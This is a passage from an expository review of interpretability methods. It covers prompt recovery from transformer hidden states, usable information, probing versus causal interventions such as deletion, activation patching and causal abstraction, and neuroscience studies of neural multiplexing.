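The theorem applies to exact numbers, but computers round them. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the theorem to every layer and tested the effect of rounding. Rounding each activation to one of 256 levels (8 bits) caused no collisions among the sampled prompts. With 16 levels (4 bits), 1,713 pairs collided in an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no collisions at 4 bits, but they had rounded the weights rather than the activations. Even at ordinary precision, collisions must exist for long prompts. The last vector of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, and picking one token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are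 more possible prompts than possible vectors. Judging by the sampled results, anyone is unlikely to come across such a collision by accident.

If the last vector identifies the prompt, an unrestricted decoder can recover anything that the prompt determines. In principle, it could look up the vector in an enormous table of prompts and their vectors, find the prompt and work out the answer from the text. For nearly any set of prompts, as for the 1,024 film reviews, the vector therefore "contains" every property of the text, so saying that it contains sentiment gives no information about sentiment in particular.

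Such decoders exist. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt one token at a time by trying candidates until the model reproduces the observed vectors. It recovered all 100 of their 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, in an average of 28 seconds each. It needs the vectors at every position, and they left efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. Using a different search method, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly. When they doubled the search steps and checked five times as many candidate tokens, this rose to 97.5%, at about 27 seconds per token instead of 15. The model and its activations were the same in both runs, so the improvement came entirely from the more extensive search.

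Simple decoders give a very different result. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to name the current token from its vector at each layer. Accuracy was high in the early layers, fell to its lowest around the middle of the network, partly recovered, and dropped again near the end. For the ordinary decoder-only models in the study, the theorem implies that the vectors identified the token at every layer. The dip in the middle therefore shows that the token became harder to read with a linear map, not that the network had discarded it.

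### Two features in one dimension

A small example from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, shows exactly how the decoder class changes the answer. Two independent features, f₁ and f₂, are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network has a single unit to store both, and it stores their difference:

h = f₁ − f₂.

One decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). With p = 0.1, the four possible cases are:

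| f₁ | f₂ | Probability | h | ReLU estimate of f₁ | Best linear estimate of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.09 | −1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The ReLU decoder is wrong only when both features are present, because they cancel out and leave h at 0. This happens with probability p², and the variance of f₁ is p(1 − p), so

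R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

For p = 0.1 this gives 0.89, for p = 0.01 it gives 0.99, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear decoder has to use the same slope on both sides of zero. When h is −1, f₁ is absent, just as it usually is when h is 0, but a straight line has to give these cases different estimates. The best one is p + h/2. Its R² is the squared correlation between f₁ and h. Since f₁ and f₂ have the same variance v and are independent, the covariance of f₁ with h is v and the variance of h is 2v, so

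R² = v² / (v × 2v) = 1/2.

A linear decoder leaves half of the variance unexplained for any p, however rare the features become. A researcher who used only linear regression would conclude that the unit represents each feature poorly, although one ReLU is enough to recover both almost perfectly. Linear regression does better than this ReLU decoder only if p is above 1/3.

The word "linear" is also ambiguous. If the researcher declares f₁ present whenever h is above 0.5, the answer is right 99% of the time at p = 0.1, compared with 90% for always answering "absent". People would also call this a linear probe because it thresholds a linear score, even though thresholding is non-linear. So a researcher who claims that a variable is linearly decodable has to state whether the probe estimates a value or picks a class, and how they scored it.

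No decoder can distinguish the case with both features from the case with neither, since h is 0 in both. If the network instead stored h = f₁ − 0.9f₂, the four cases would give 0, 1, −0.9 and 0.1, which are all different. The injectivity theorem leads us to expect this, because random weights are never exactly opposite. An unrestricted decoder would recover both features perfectly, but only by treating 0.1 as completely different from 0. A later layer that applies a simple function to h would give almost the same output for both values.

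### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the decoder class into the definition of information. They write V for the set of predictors that an observer may use, such as all logistic probes. The predictors must include ones that ignore the input and always give the same probabilities. The remaining uncertainty about a variable Y, given the activations X, is the smallest average surprise that any predictor in V can achieve:

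H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(y|x).

Here f(y|x) is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct value y. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that don't get to use X. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

In practice, a researcher fits a probe and measures how much the activations lower average surprise on held-out data. Suppose that half the film reviews are positive, and that the sentiment probe always gives 90% probability to the label it predicts and is correct for 90% of the reviews. Without the activations, the average surprise is 1 bit per review. With them it is 0.469 bits, so the probe extracts 0.531 bits, the same as the bit-flipping channel's capacity. A probe with the same accuracy that always gives 99.9% probability to the label it predicts extracts only about 0.002 bits, because its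 surprise is very high when it is wrong. A better predictor in V may exist, so one probe's result is a lower limit on the usable information, apart from sampling error.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of this measure for single cases, which can be negative. When the 90% probe is right about a review, the activations supply log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. When it is wrong, they supply log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −2.32 bits, and the probe would have given the correct label a higher probability without them. The average over all the reviews is again 0.531. The single-case values are useful for finding which kinds of review a probe fails on.

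If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with a fixed bell-shaped error, usable information equals R² times the variance of Y, up to the choice of units. Both earlier conclusions about the two-feature example are therefore special cases of one definition. At p = 0.1, h removes about 0.39 of the 0.47 bits of uncertainty about f₁. A logistic probe can get arbitrarily close to extracting all 0.39 bits, while linear regression still explains only half of the variance.

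Usable information also differs from Shannon's in that processing an input can increase it. Under Shannon's definition, no calculation on X can increase its information about Y, a rule known as the data processing inequality. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the encrypted and decrypted versions of a message have the same mutual information with its topic, but a language program can work out the topic only from the decrypted version, so decryption increases the usable information. They describe this as a violation of the inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) puts it better when it says that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. This is also a fair description of what most people mean when they say a network "extracts" the sentiment of a text.

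Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for vectors with many dimensions, as a later section discusses. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently simple class V, the estimate from a sample approaches the true value at a known rate as the sample grows.

The researcher chooses V, and some choices reveal more about the network than others. Kriegeskorte and Douglas favour operations that a single neuron could carry out, because a downstream neuron could then read out the same information directly. The equivalent in a transformer is a linear map followed by an MLP unit's activation function. This class includes the ReLU decoder from the two-feature example, so a purely linear probe can miss information that an MLP unit could read. But a large neural-network probe may do computation that would take the transformer several more layers.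 For the film reviews, a complete claim would be that logistic probes can extract at least 0.53 bits about the positive or negative label from the residual stream after layer 12, at the last token of reviews from this collection.

### Decodable, but a tiny part of the activity

Decoding scores do not measure how much of a layer's activity a property accounts for. Suppose one unit outputs +10 or −10 depending on who is speaking, and another outputs +1 or −1 depending on whether the current sound is a vowel. Probes recover both properties perfectly, but the speaker accounts for a variance of 100 and the vowel for a variance of 1, so the vowel contributes only about 1% of the total.

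In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in trained networks. They studied BERT, a text model, and three versions of wav2vec2, a speech model with 12 layers and 768 dimensions: one trained only on unlabelled audio, one trained further to recognise speech and one trained further to identify speakers. For about 230,000 short slices of audiobooks, they listed the speaker, acoustic measurements such as pitch, the probability of each speech sound, the grammar of the sentence and a 100-number description of the word's meaning. They fitted a ridge regression to predict each layer's activations from all of these variables, using 80% of the data, and measured the unexplained variance on the remaining 20%. Then they removed one group of variables at a time, refitted the regression and measured how much the unexplained variance rose. They also trained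 ordinary probes for comparison.

| Version of wav2vec2 | Property | Decoding | Effect of removing it from the encoding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled audio only | Speaker | 94.5% balanced accuracy at the best layer | Smaller than for speech sounds |
| Unlabelled audio only | Speech sound | 70.3% balanced accuracy at the best layer | Larger than for the speaker |
| Speaker identification, top layers | Speaker | High | Unexplained variance rises close to 100% |
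| Speaker identification, top layers | Speech sound | Clearly above the baseline | Almost none |
| Speech recognition, top layers | Speaker | Above the baseline | Very small |

The clearest case is the model tuned to identify speakers. A probe can still decode speech sounds from its top layers, but they explain a negligible share of the variance there, and nearly everything the encoding model can predict depends on the speaker. Decoding scores are also a poor way to rank properties. The untuned model's scores of 94.5% and 70.3% can't be compared directly, because the tasks differ in difficulty and guessing the most common speaker is right only about 0.4% of the time.

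The encoding model can also separate properties that usually occur together. Many words are nearly always nouns or nearly always verbs, so a probe for grammar may be detecting particular words instead. When Shen and colleagues removed the grammatical variables from the encoding model but kept the word meanings, the unexplained variance rose, both in BERT and in the speech models. Grammar therefore explained some variance that word meanings did not, although removing word meanings had a larger effect.

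Removing variables also makes the regression smaller, which might by itself weaken the fit. To check this, Shen and colleagues shuffled a group's values among the samples instead of deleting the group, and got nearly the same results. But when they compressed the 100-number word description to 25 numbers, the same as the number of acoustic measurements, its contribution fell to about 57% of the original. With 10 numbers it fell to about 29%. A property's apparent contribution therefore depends partly on how many numbers the researcher uses to describe it. Shen and colleagues put more trust in comparisons of the same property across models than in rankings of different properties within a model. Two variables that carry the same information can also both appear unimportant, because the regression can still use one when the other is removed.

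### Explained variance is not importance either

Speech sounds may hardly matter in the top layers of the speaker-identification model, since its task is to ignore what people say, but the small share of variance they explain doesn't show this. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about its input. One answer was a simple linear function of the input and the other a complicated non-linear one. The network answered both perfectly on new data, using a linear readout from the final hidden layer for each. Yet in that layer the easy answer explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

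Ranking the easy and hard features by variance would have made the hard one look minor, although half of the network's task depended on it. Lampinen and colleagues attribute most of the gap in variance to two causes. One is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned first take up more of the variance. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. The other is that a complicated feature can be computed in several ways, and a network may mix them, which spreads the signal over more dimensions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) had earlier found that a feature's frequency in the data and its position in a sequence also affect how much of the variance it takes up.

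The bias affects any method that looks for large variance. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, showed clear clusters for the easy answer and hardly any trace of the hard one. Comparisons between networks can be misleading for the same reason. A network trained on both questions looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question, and very different from one trained only on the hard question. Sparse autoencoders may also miss low-variance features, because they are trained to reconstruct activations with little squared error, and leaving out such a feature adds little to that error.

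Lampinen and colleagues' most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a technique that lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The computer's internal states look nothing like the quantities in the calculation, but the result, once decrypted, is correct. Nobody has suggested that language models do this, but the example shows that a system can depend completely on a variable that neither a simple probe nor its share of the variance would reveal.

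## Testing whether the network uses what can be read out

A probe can accurately read a variable from activity that has no effect on the network's answer. To show that the network uses the variable, a researcher has to find a part of the network that depends on it, usually by changing activations during a forward pass and measuring the effects.

### Variables that a network carries but does not need

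Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from these networks with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The probe's accuracy was 80% to 83% for networks trained on the same amount of ordinary data, in which tense varied.

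Much of this came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, and again it made little difference whether tense had varied in training. In a simpler experiment, networks had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. The researchers inserted a c at random into half of the strings. The c had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units retained less of this information. Training rewards a network for keeping what the task requires, but doesn't force it to discard other information while it has room.

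The same gap exists in human vision. In *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018) decoded the category of what people saw from activity throughout the visual brain. They then tested whether the same classifier could predict how people categorised what they saw. Only some of the decodable representations predicted behaviour, most strongly those in the anterior ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain. *Decoding the Brain*, a philosophical critique of these methods, treats such a match with behaviour as relatively weak evidence that the brain uses the information, because it is still a correlation.

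Some philosophers include use in the definition of representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes Harding's criterion that activations represent a variable for a task only if the system uses the information about that variable to perform the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann require the same of anything researchers call a model's "belief".

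### Deleting, swapping and shifting

The simplest deletion removes the part of an activation vector h that lies along a direction u of length 1:

h′ = h − (u · h)u.

If the activations are (3, 1) and the direction u is (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 2.6. Deleting the component along u means subtracting 2.6u, or (1.56, 2.08), which leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose dot product with u is zero.

One deletion is rarely enough, because other directions may also predict the variable. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore fitted a linear probe, deleted the directions it used, fitted a new probe to what remained, and repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They did this to the vectors from which BERT predicts words, then measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number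 of random directions. Without deletion, BERT was right 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted, out of 768 | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
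| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

The two kinds of part-of-speech label give the clearest evidence of use, since deleting them hurt performance far more than deleting random directions did. The starts and ends of phrases were easy to decode, yet deleting that information did not hurt performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the network may use it only in earlier layers.

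The result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks, because the procedure deleted nearly all of the space and random deletion was almost as destructive. In a second experiment, BERT predicted hidden words, as in its training, and both deletions gave 4.67% accuracy. Deleting information about where phrases end lowered accuracy slightly in that experiment, from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random deletion lowered it to 57.3%. So a finding that information is "unused" applies only to the layer and task tested.

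This kind of deletion also removes anything that correlates with the property. Williams and colleagues report Harding's argument that researchers can't use it to distinguish the property they have in mind from a confounding one. In the film-review example, it would delete the presence of "great" along with sentiment. And it removes only what a linear probe can find, so a later MLP might still recover the variable.

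A swap, or activation patching, is more specific. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, a source and a base, and copies activations from the source run into the same place in the base run. Copying a whole vector shows that something in it matters. To test one direction, the researcher copies only that component:

h′ = h_base + (u · h_source − u · h_base)u.

Suppose the dot product with the sentiment direction u is 2.6 for a favourable review and −1.4 for an unfavourable one. Swapping in the favourable review's value then adds 4u to the unfavourable review's vector. If the direction carries only sentiment, the model's next words should become favourable, while the film's title and the language of the review stay the same. The swap gives this component a value that occurs in normal operation, whereas deleting the component may not.

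A shift, which researchers often call steering, adds a chosen amount of a direction:

h′ = h + αu.

The researcher can vary α to test whether a larger change has a larger effect. Very large values can produce activations that no text would. A direction taken from a probe's weights may also change other variables, such as the review's length in the two-unit example.

After any of these interventions, the researcher should measure both the output and the activity of later components. The output shows whether the change matters for the task. The later activity shows which components respond, and so which may be the reader. It can also reveal an effect that never reaches the output because something else cancels it.

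### A network that counts

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied swaps and probes to the same vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a token. It also has a CLS (classification) token, which corresponds to no patch, and it takes its answer from that token's final state. They started with a 12-layer network already trained on photographs and trained it further to count between 1 and 10 black shapes, which were squares one patch in size and rectangles three patches long. They made 100 images for each count and kept a quarter of them for testing. The trained network counted perfectly on both the training and test images.

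Huang and Chang then made pairs of images by erasing shapes. In the simplest pair, one image contained objects A and B and the other only A. At each layer, they copied the activations of an object or of the CLS token from one image's run into the other's and checked whether the answer changed. They also trained linear probes to predict the count from a single token.

| Tokens | Layers | Linear probe for the count | Effect of a swap |
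|---|---|---|---|
| Object patches | Early | Low accuracy | Copying B in, or replacing it with an empty patch, changes the answer |
| Object patches | Middle | Rising but imprecise | Copying A changes the answer, although both images contain A |
| Object patches | Final | Over 90% | None |
| CLS token | Middle | Rises to over 90% | None |
| CLS token | Final | High | The answer changes to the source image's count |

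The middle layers gave the most surprising result. Replacing A's activations in the one-object image with those from the two-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, and the opposite swap changed it from 2 to 1. Both images contain A, so neither swap would have changed the answer if A's activations described only A. By the middle layers, A's patches must have carried information about the rest of the image.

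The activations copied from the object patches carried incomplete information about the count. In another pair of images, one had a rectangle and three squares, and the other had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's activations from the first image into the second raised the answer from 1 to 2. Copying a square's activations as well raised it to 3, but copying those of the rectangle and any two squares never raised it to 4. Huang and Chang tried 20 pairs and found the same general pattern. They tentatively suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still gathering evidence from the object patches and writing it to the CLS token, so a count swapped into that token has little influence on the final answer.

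There is strong evidence that the network does not use the count in the late object patches. After the last attention layer it cannot, because information can no longer move from a patch to the CLS token. But in the four-object example, copying the rectangle had no effect in any of the last three layers. It is less certain that the count is hard to decode from the middle patches. The probes were linear, read one token at a time and had about 750 training images for 768 dimensions, so a better probe might have recovered more.

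### When other components compensate

A network may use a component even if deleting it leaves the output unchanged. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda on deleting attention heads, the units that run in parallel within an attention layer. Later components partly made up for the loss, an effect called self-repair, and the amount varied from input to input.

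Suppose a head adds 3 points to the correct word's score, but when a researcher deletes it, a later head adds 2 points more than usual. The score falls by only 1 point, so a researcher who measures only the output will underestimate the first head's normal contribution by a factor of three. Recording the later head as well would reveal the other 2 points.

Interventions can exaggerate a component's importance too. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but birds whose region is permanently destroyed recover their song. Hu and colleagues explain that the sudden silence disrupts circuits downstream, so it doesn't isolate what the region itself does. Similarly, a deletion in a network can give later layers a vector unlike any they normally receive, and this may cause the damage, rather than the loss of the variable. Deleting random directions helps estimate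 how much damage of this kind to expect.

### When the mapping does the work

Swaps can mislead if the researcher has too much freedom in choosing what to swap. In an approach called causal abstraction, researchers test whether a network implements a certain algorithm, often by fitting an invertible function, the alignment map, that converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. They assign some of these numbers to one of the algorithm's intermediate variables, swap those numbers between two inputs, convert the list back into activations and let the network finish. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's output when that variable is swapped in the same way.

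Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under fairly weak assumptions, if the map can be any invertible function, a network that solves a task passes this test for any algorithm that solves the same task. Suppose a network labels film reviews as positive or negative. One algorithm for the same job first computes w, which is 1 for positive reviews with an even number of letters and negative reviews with an odd number, and 0 for all others. It then counts the letters again and answers "positive" if the number is even and w is 1, or if the number is odd and w is 0. This algorithm is always right, but nobody would expect a network to work this way.

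The network can still pass the test. Each review produces a different vector, so a flexible enough map can put w in one number and use the remaining numbers to identify the review. Suppose the researcher takes a positive review with an even number of letters, for which w is 1, and changes w to 0. The algorithm's answer becomes "negative". No real review produces this combination of numbers, so the inverse map can turn it into any unused vector, including one that makes the network answer "negative". The network then gives the algorithm's answer because the map, rather than the network, implements the algorithm.

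The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs produce different vectors at every layer, and that, at each layer, every output can be produced by some vector. It also assumes that the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps, and that it solves the task.

The problem was worse in experiments, where the test also succeeded on networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which two people, such as Juana and Kristi, find something and one gives it to the other. The model has to name the recipient. The algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order in which the names appear. On Pythia language models with random weights, non-linear maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Linear maps approached that accuracy only on a fully trained model, and their accuracy followed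 the model's own performance more closely.

A linear map may miss variables that a network stores in a non-linear form, while an unrestricted map can find anything. This is the decoder-class problem applied to interventions. Sutter and colleagues have no general solution and recommend deciding case by case. A researcher with reason to think that a variable is linear can restrict the map to linear functions. Otherwise, the researcher has to examine how accuracy changes with the map's complexity. Sutter and colleagues also stress testing on new inputs, since their non-linear map did poorly when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data. The case for linear maps has some empirical support. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent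 networks trained to repeat sequences do have them.

Linear maps can also produce false results. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team, describes a neuron that tracks the gender of a sentence's subject but has no effect on anything. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose this neuron outputs −3 for a man and 3 for a woman. A second neuron controls the verb, giving "is" below zero and "are" above, and it outputs −1 for every singular subject. The two neurons then output (−3, −1) for a sentence about a man and (3, −1) for one about a woman.

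Swapping either neuron alone from the woman's sentence into the man's leaves the verb as "is". But a swap along the diagonal between them, the direction (0.71, 0.71), adds (3, 3) to the man's vector, giving (0, 2), and the network writes "are". The swap has used a difference in one neuron to change the other, which makes it look, wrongly, as if the network has a feature that makes verbs plural for women. Sutter and colleagues call such a combination of neurons a parasite feature.

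Sutter and colleagues found such a feature in Llama 3.1 8B for the carried 1 in two-digit addition, a variable that an interpretability benchmark had treated as a plausible step in the model's calculation. Swapping this feature changed the tens digit as the algorithm predicts. But deleting the two dimensions that contained it lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. They acknowledge that self-repair could be hiding a larger effect. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was also at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. In the same analysis of real subject-verb agreement, the two directions could be lined up.

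### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues, in their survey of superposition, sort claims about features into six levels. The right-hand column applies them to the film reviews.

| Level | Claim | Evidence for a sentiment feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a baseline that ignores the activations | Any probe that beats the baseline |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated class of decoders recovers the feature to a stated accuracy | A linear probe reaches the target on new reviews |
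| 3. Identification | The feature's own direction is known, apart from its sign and scale | A method recovers the direction in which sentiment moves the activations, not just one that predicts it |
| 4. Functional substitution | The network behaves the same with activations rebuilt from the estimated features | The model continues reviews as before |
| 5. Causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Shifting the direction changes the next words by way of named components |
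| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to | It predicts how later components and the output respond to new swaps |

Reaching one level does not guarantee reaching the earlier ones. In the counting network, the middle object patches changed the answer although a linear probe could not accurately recover the count from them. Level 5 also requires the effect to run "through the claimed pathway", because a parasite feature changes behaviour by a route the network does not normally use.

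Hu and colleagues offer principles, drawn largely from neuroscience, for moving from one kind of evidence to the next. They start with measurement, because activation patching results can depend on how the researcher corrupts the input and scores the output. They then advise treating the choice of what to study, such as a neuron, a direction or a circuit, as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, experimenters could still decode task variables after excluding the individually selective neurons, so a study of those neurons alone would have missed task information carried by other neurons.

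Information can be present in a system without the system using it, and evidence that a component matters is not enough to establish what the component does. For that, the researcher has to predict where and when an intervention will have effects, and what it will leave unchanged.

Tests also need to account for how components depend on one another, as an experiment on mice illustrates. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its anterior lateral motor cortex show activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was displaced but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Each side could apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which no experiment on one side alone could have shown. Deleting one component of a network at a time can miss this kind of dependence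 for the same reason.

Finally, Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what stays the same across tasks, models and training runs, and then reconsidering what to study. Separately trained sparse autoencoders, for instance, may learn different individual features that occupy the same subspace. Hu and colleagues set no thresholds and present no new experiments. Their main addition to the six levels is attention to what each component does and how the components work together.

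Three sentences show how much the choice of verb matters:

- "The object patches in the final layers encode the count" is true at level 2, because linear probes recover the count with over 90% accuracy. At level 5 it is false, because swapping those patches has no effect.
- "BERT uses parts of speech to predict words" is a level 5 claim. The deletion experiment supports it, and the reader is easy to name, since the altered vectors go straight to the part of BERT that predicts words. What remains open is whether the damage came from losing parts of speech or something correlated with them.
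- "Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers by computing a carried 1 in layer 20" is a level 6 claim. The successful swaps do not establish it, and the deletion and the right angle both count against the feature that the researchers found. The model may still compute a carried 1 somewhere else, or in another form.

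## Telling multiplexing from superposition

Probes often recover several variables from the same activity. Researchers may then say that a layer "multiplexes" the variables or holds them "in superposition", but the terms refer to different ways of keeping signals separate. Engineers design a multiplexed line to carry all its signals at once, whereas superposition works only because most signals are absent most of the time.

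### Sharing a line

Engineers multiplex when they send several independent signals along one line and separate them at the far end. With time division, the senders take turns, and the receiver needs a clock to track whose turn it is. With frequency division, each sender keeps to its own band of frequencies, as radio stations do, and the receiver tunes in to one band. With code division, all senders transmit at the same time over the same frequencies, but each multiplies its signal by a pattern that the receiver also has.

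Code division is the closest of these to what can happen in a vector of activations. Suppose that sender A has the pattern (1, 1) and wants to send the number a, while sender B has the pattern (−1, 1) and wants to send b. Their signals add up, so the line carries a − b and then a + b. To recover a, the receiver multiplies these two numbers by A's pattern and adds the results:

(a − b) + (a + b) = 2a.

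B's pattern gives −(a − b) + (a + b) = 2b. If a is 3 and b is 1, the line carries 2 and then 4, and the receiver gets 6 and 2, which it halves to recover 3 and 1. This works for any a and b because the two patterns are at right angles (their dot product is zero). A third sender cannot join, because no other pattern of two numbers is at right angles to both. To make room for one, the engineer would have to make every pattern longer, which takes more time on the line.

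In *Time Is of the Essence*, Cariani and Baker (2022) discuss all three methods as possibilities for the brain. They add that activity counts as a code only if the rest of the nervous system can read it reliably. Experiments on multiplexing in brains have mostly found signals that a receiver could separate, without finding a receiver that separates them.

### Two properties of a vibration

When a finger moves across a textured surface, the skin vibrates at some amplitude and frequency. Harvey, Saal and colleagues (2013), in *Multiplexing Stimulus Information through Rate and Temporal Codes in Primate Somatosensory Cortex*, vibrated the skin of macaques' hands at 50 to 800 cycles a second and recorded 211 neurons in the part of the cortex that handles touch. The neurons fired faster as the amplitude rose, but only 3% of them had a firing rate that depended on the frequency of a simple vibration.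 The timing of the spikes depended on the frequency instead. About half of the neurons tended to fire at a particular point in the vibration's cycle, and a few did so even at 800 cycles a second, which requires timing precise to less than a millisecond.

One neuron can carry both properties of a vibration. A vibration of 200 cycles a second, for example, repeats every 5 milliseconds. The neuron might fire 40 spikes a second when the vibration is weak and 80 when it is strong (these rates are invented). It skips many cycles, but the gaps between its spikes are always multiples of 5 milliseconds. One reader can get the amplitude by counting spikes over a tenth of a second, while another gets the frequency from the gaps.

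Harvey and colleagues also had people feel pairs of complex vibrations and rate how different the two felt. Differences in the firing rates of the monkeys' neurons accounted for 41% of the variance in these ratings. Differences in the gaps between spikes, which reflect both rate and timing, accounted for 67%. This is better evidence than decoding alone, because it connects the timing to perception. Still, the neurons and the ratings came from different species. Harvey and colleagues note that a more conclusive test would link trial-to-trial changes in spike timing with what the same animal perceives.

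### Alternating between two objects

Many sensory neurons respond to a wide range of stimuli, so two objects can easily activate the same neuron. In *Single neurons may encode simultaneous stimuli by switching between activity patterns*, Caruso, Mohl and colleagues (2018) tested whether such neurons alternate between encoding one object and the other. They trained monkeys to look towards each sound they heard, and played either one sound or two at once, 30 degrees apart, while recording 166 neurons in the inferior colliculus. This is an early part of the auditory pathway, where firing rates vary with a sound's location.

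When two sounds were played together, a neuron's response, averaged over trials, was usually close to the average of its responses to each sound alone. A neuron that fired at this average rate on every trial would indicate one sound halfway between the two, yet the monkeys correctly located both sounds on 72% to 77% of trials. Averaging may have hidden differences between trials. If a neuron fires 20 spikes for sound A and 60 for sound B, an average of 40 for both together could mean about 40 spikes on every trial, or 20 on half of the trials and 60 on the others.

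Caruso and colleagues compared these possibilities with two more. In one, the response always matched the response to the same one of the two sounds. In the other, it fell outside the range between the responses to each sound alone. They had suitable data for 363 combinations of a neuron and a pair of sounds. In 72 of these, one possibility had a probability above 95%, and in 50 of the 72 it was a mixture of A-like and B-like trials. They found similar alternation in 105 neurons from a face-selective area of the visual cortex.

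Alternation between trials is not quite time division, though. If a neuron responds only to A for a whole trial, its spikes carry no information about B. The monkey has to look at both sounds on that trial, so other neurons must carry the information about B. Caruso and colleagues also found some switching within trials, but the evidence was weaker. Of the 18 combinations they confidently classed as intermediate, 28% showed this switching and 22% showed a steady average.

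Jun, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Coordinated multiplexing of information about separate objects in visual cortex*, analysed recordings from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, made while monkeys saw two striped patches (gratings). When the patches were side by side, 33% of the confidently classified cases were mixtures, compared with 2% when the patches overlapped and fused into a single plaid. This comparison is not perfectly clean, because the overlapping patches were also larger and the monkeys were doing a different task. In V4, a later visual area, mixtures occurred with both arrangements. But Schmehl, Caruso and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple objects evoke fluctuating responses in several regions of the visual pathway*, found that MT, an area that processes motion, showed the same contrast as V1. Earlier, Li, Kozyrev and colleagues (2016), in *Neurons in Primate Visual Cortex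 Alternate between Responses to Multiple Stimuli*, had found that most of the 109 MT neurons they analysed responded mainly to one stimulus at a time.

If all the V1 neurons had switched together, V1 would have represented only one of the two patches on each trial. Neurons that preferred the same patch tended to rise and fall together, with a median correlation of 0.25, but the median was only −0.05 for neurons that preferred different patches. In one session with ten alternating neurons and 18 trials, some neurons responded as if to A and others as if to B on every trial. Jun and colleagues conclude that V1 leans towards one object on each trial without losing the other. This looks more like signals dividing many lines between them, with the division changing from trial to trial, than like signals taking turns on one line.

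Caruso and colleagues sketched two circuits that could separate the signals again. In one, each receiving neuron responds only to a narrow range of input rates, so alternating rates activate different neurons and the circuit needs no clock. In the other, a switch sends the input to two output neurons in turn, which requires a clock shared with whatever controls the alternation. Both circuits are hypothetical, so the reader and the codebook would be marked "absent" in the five-part check applied earlier to layer 12.

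### Mixed selectivity is a different claim

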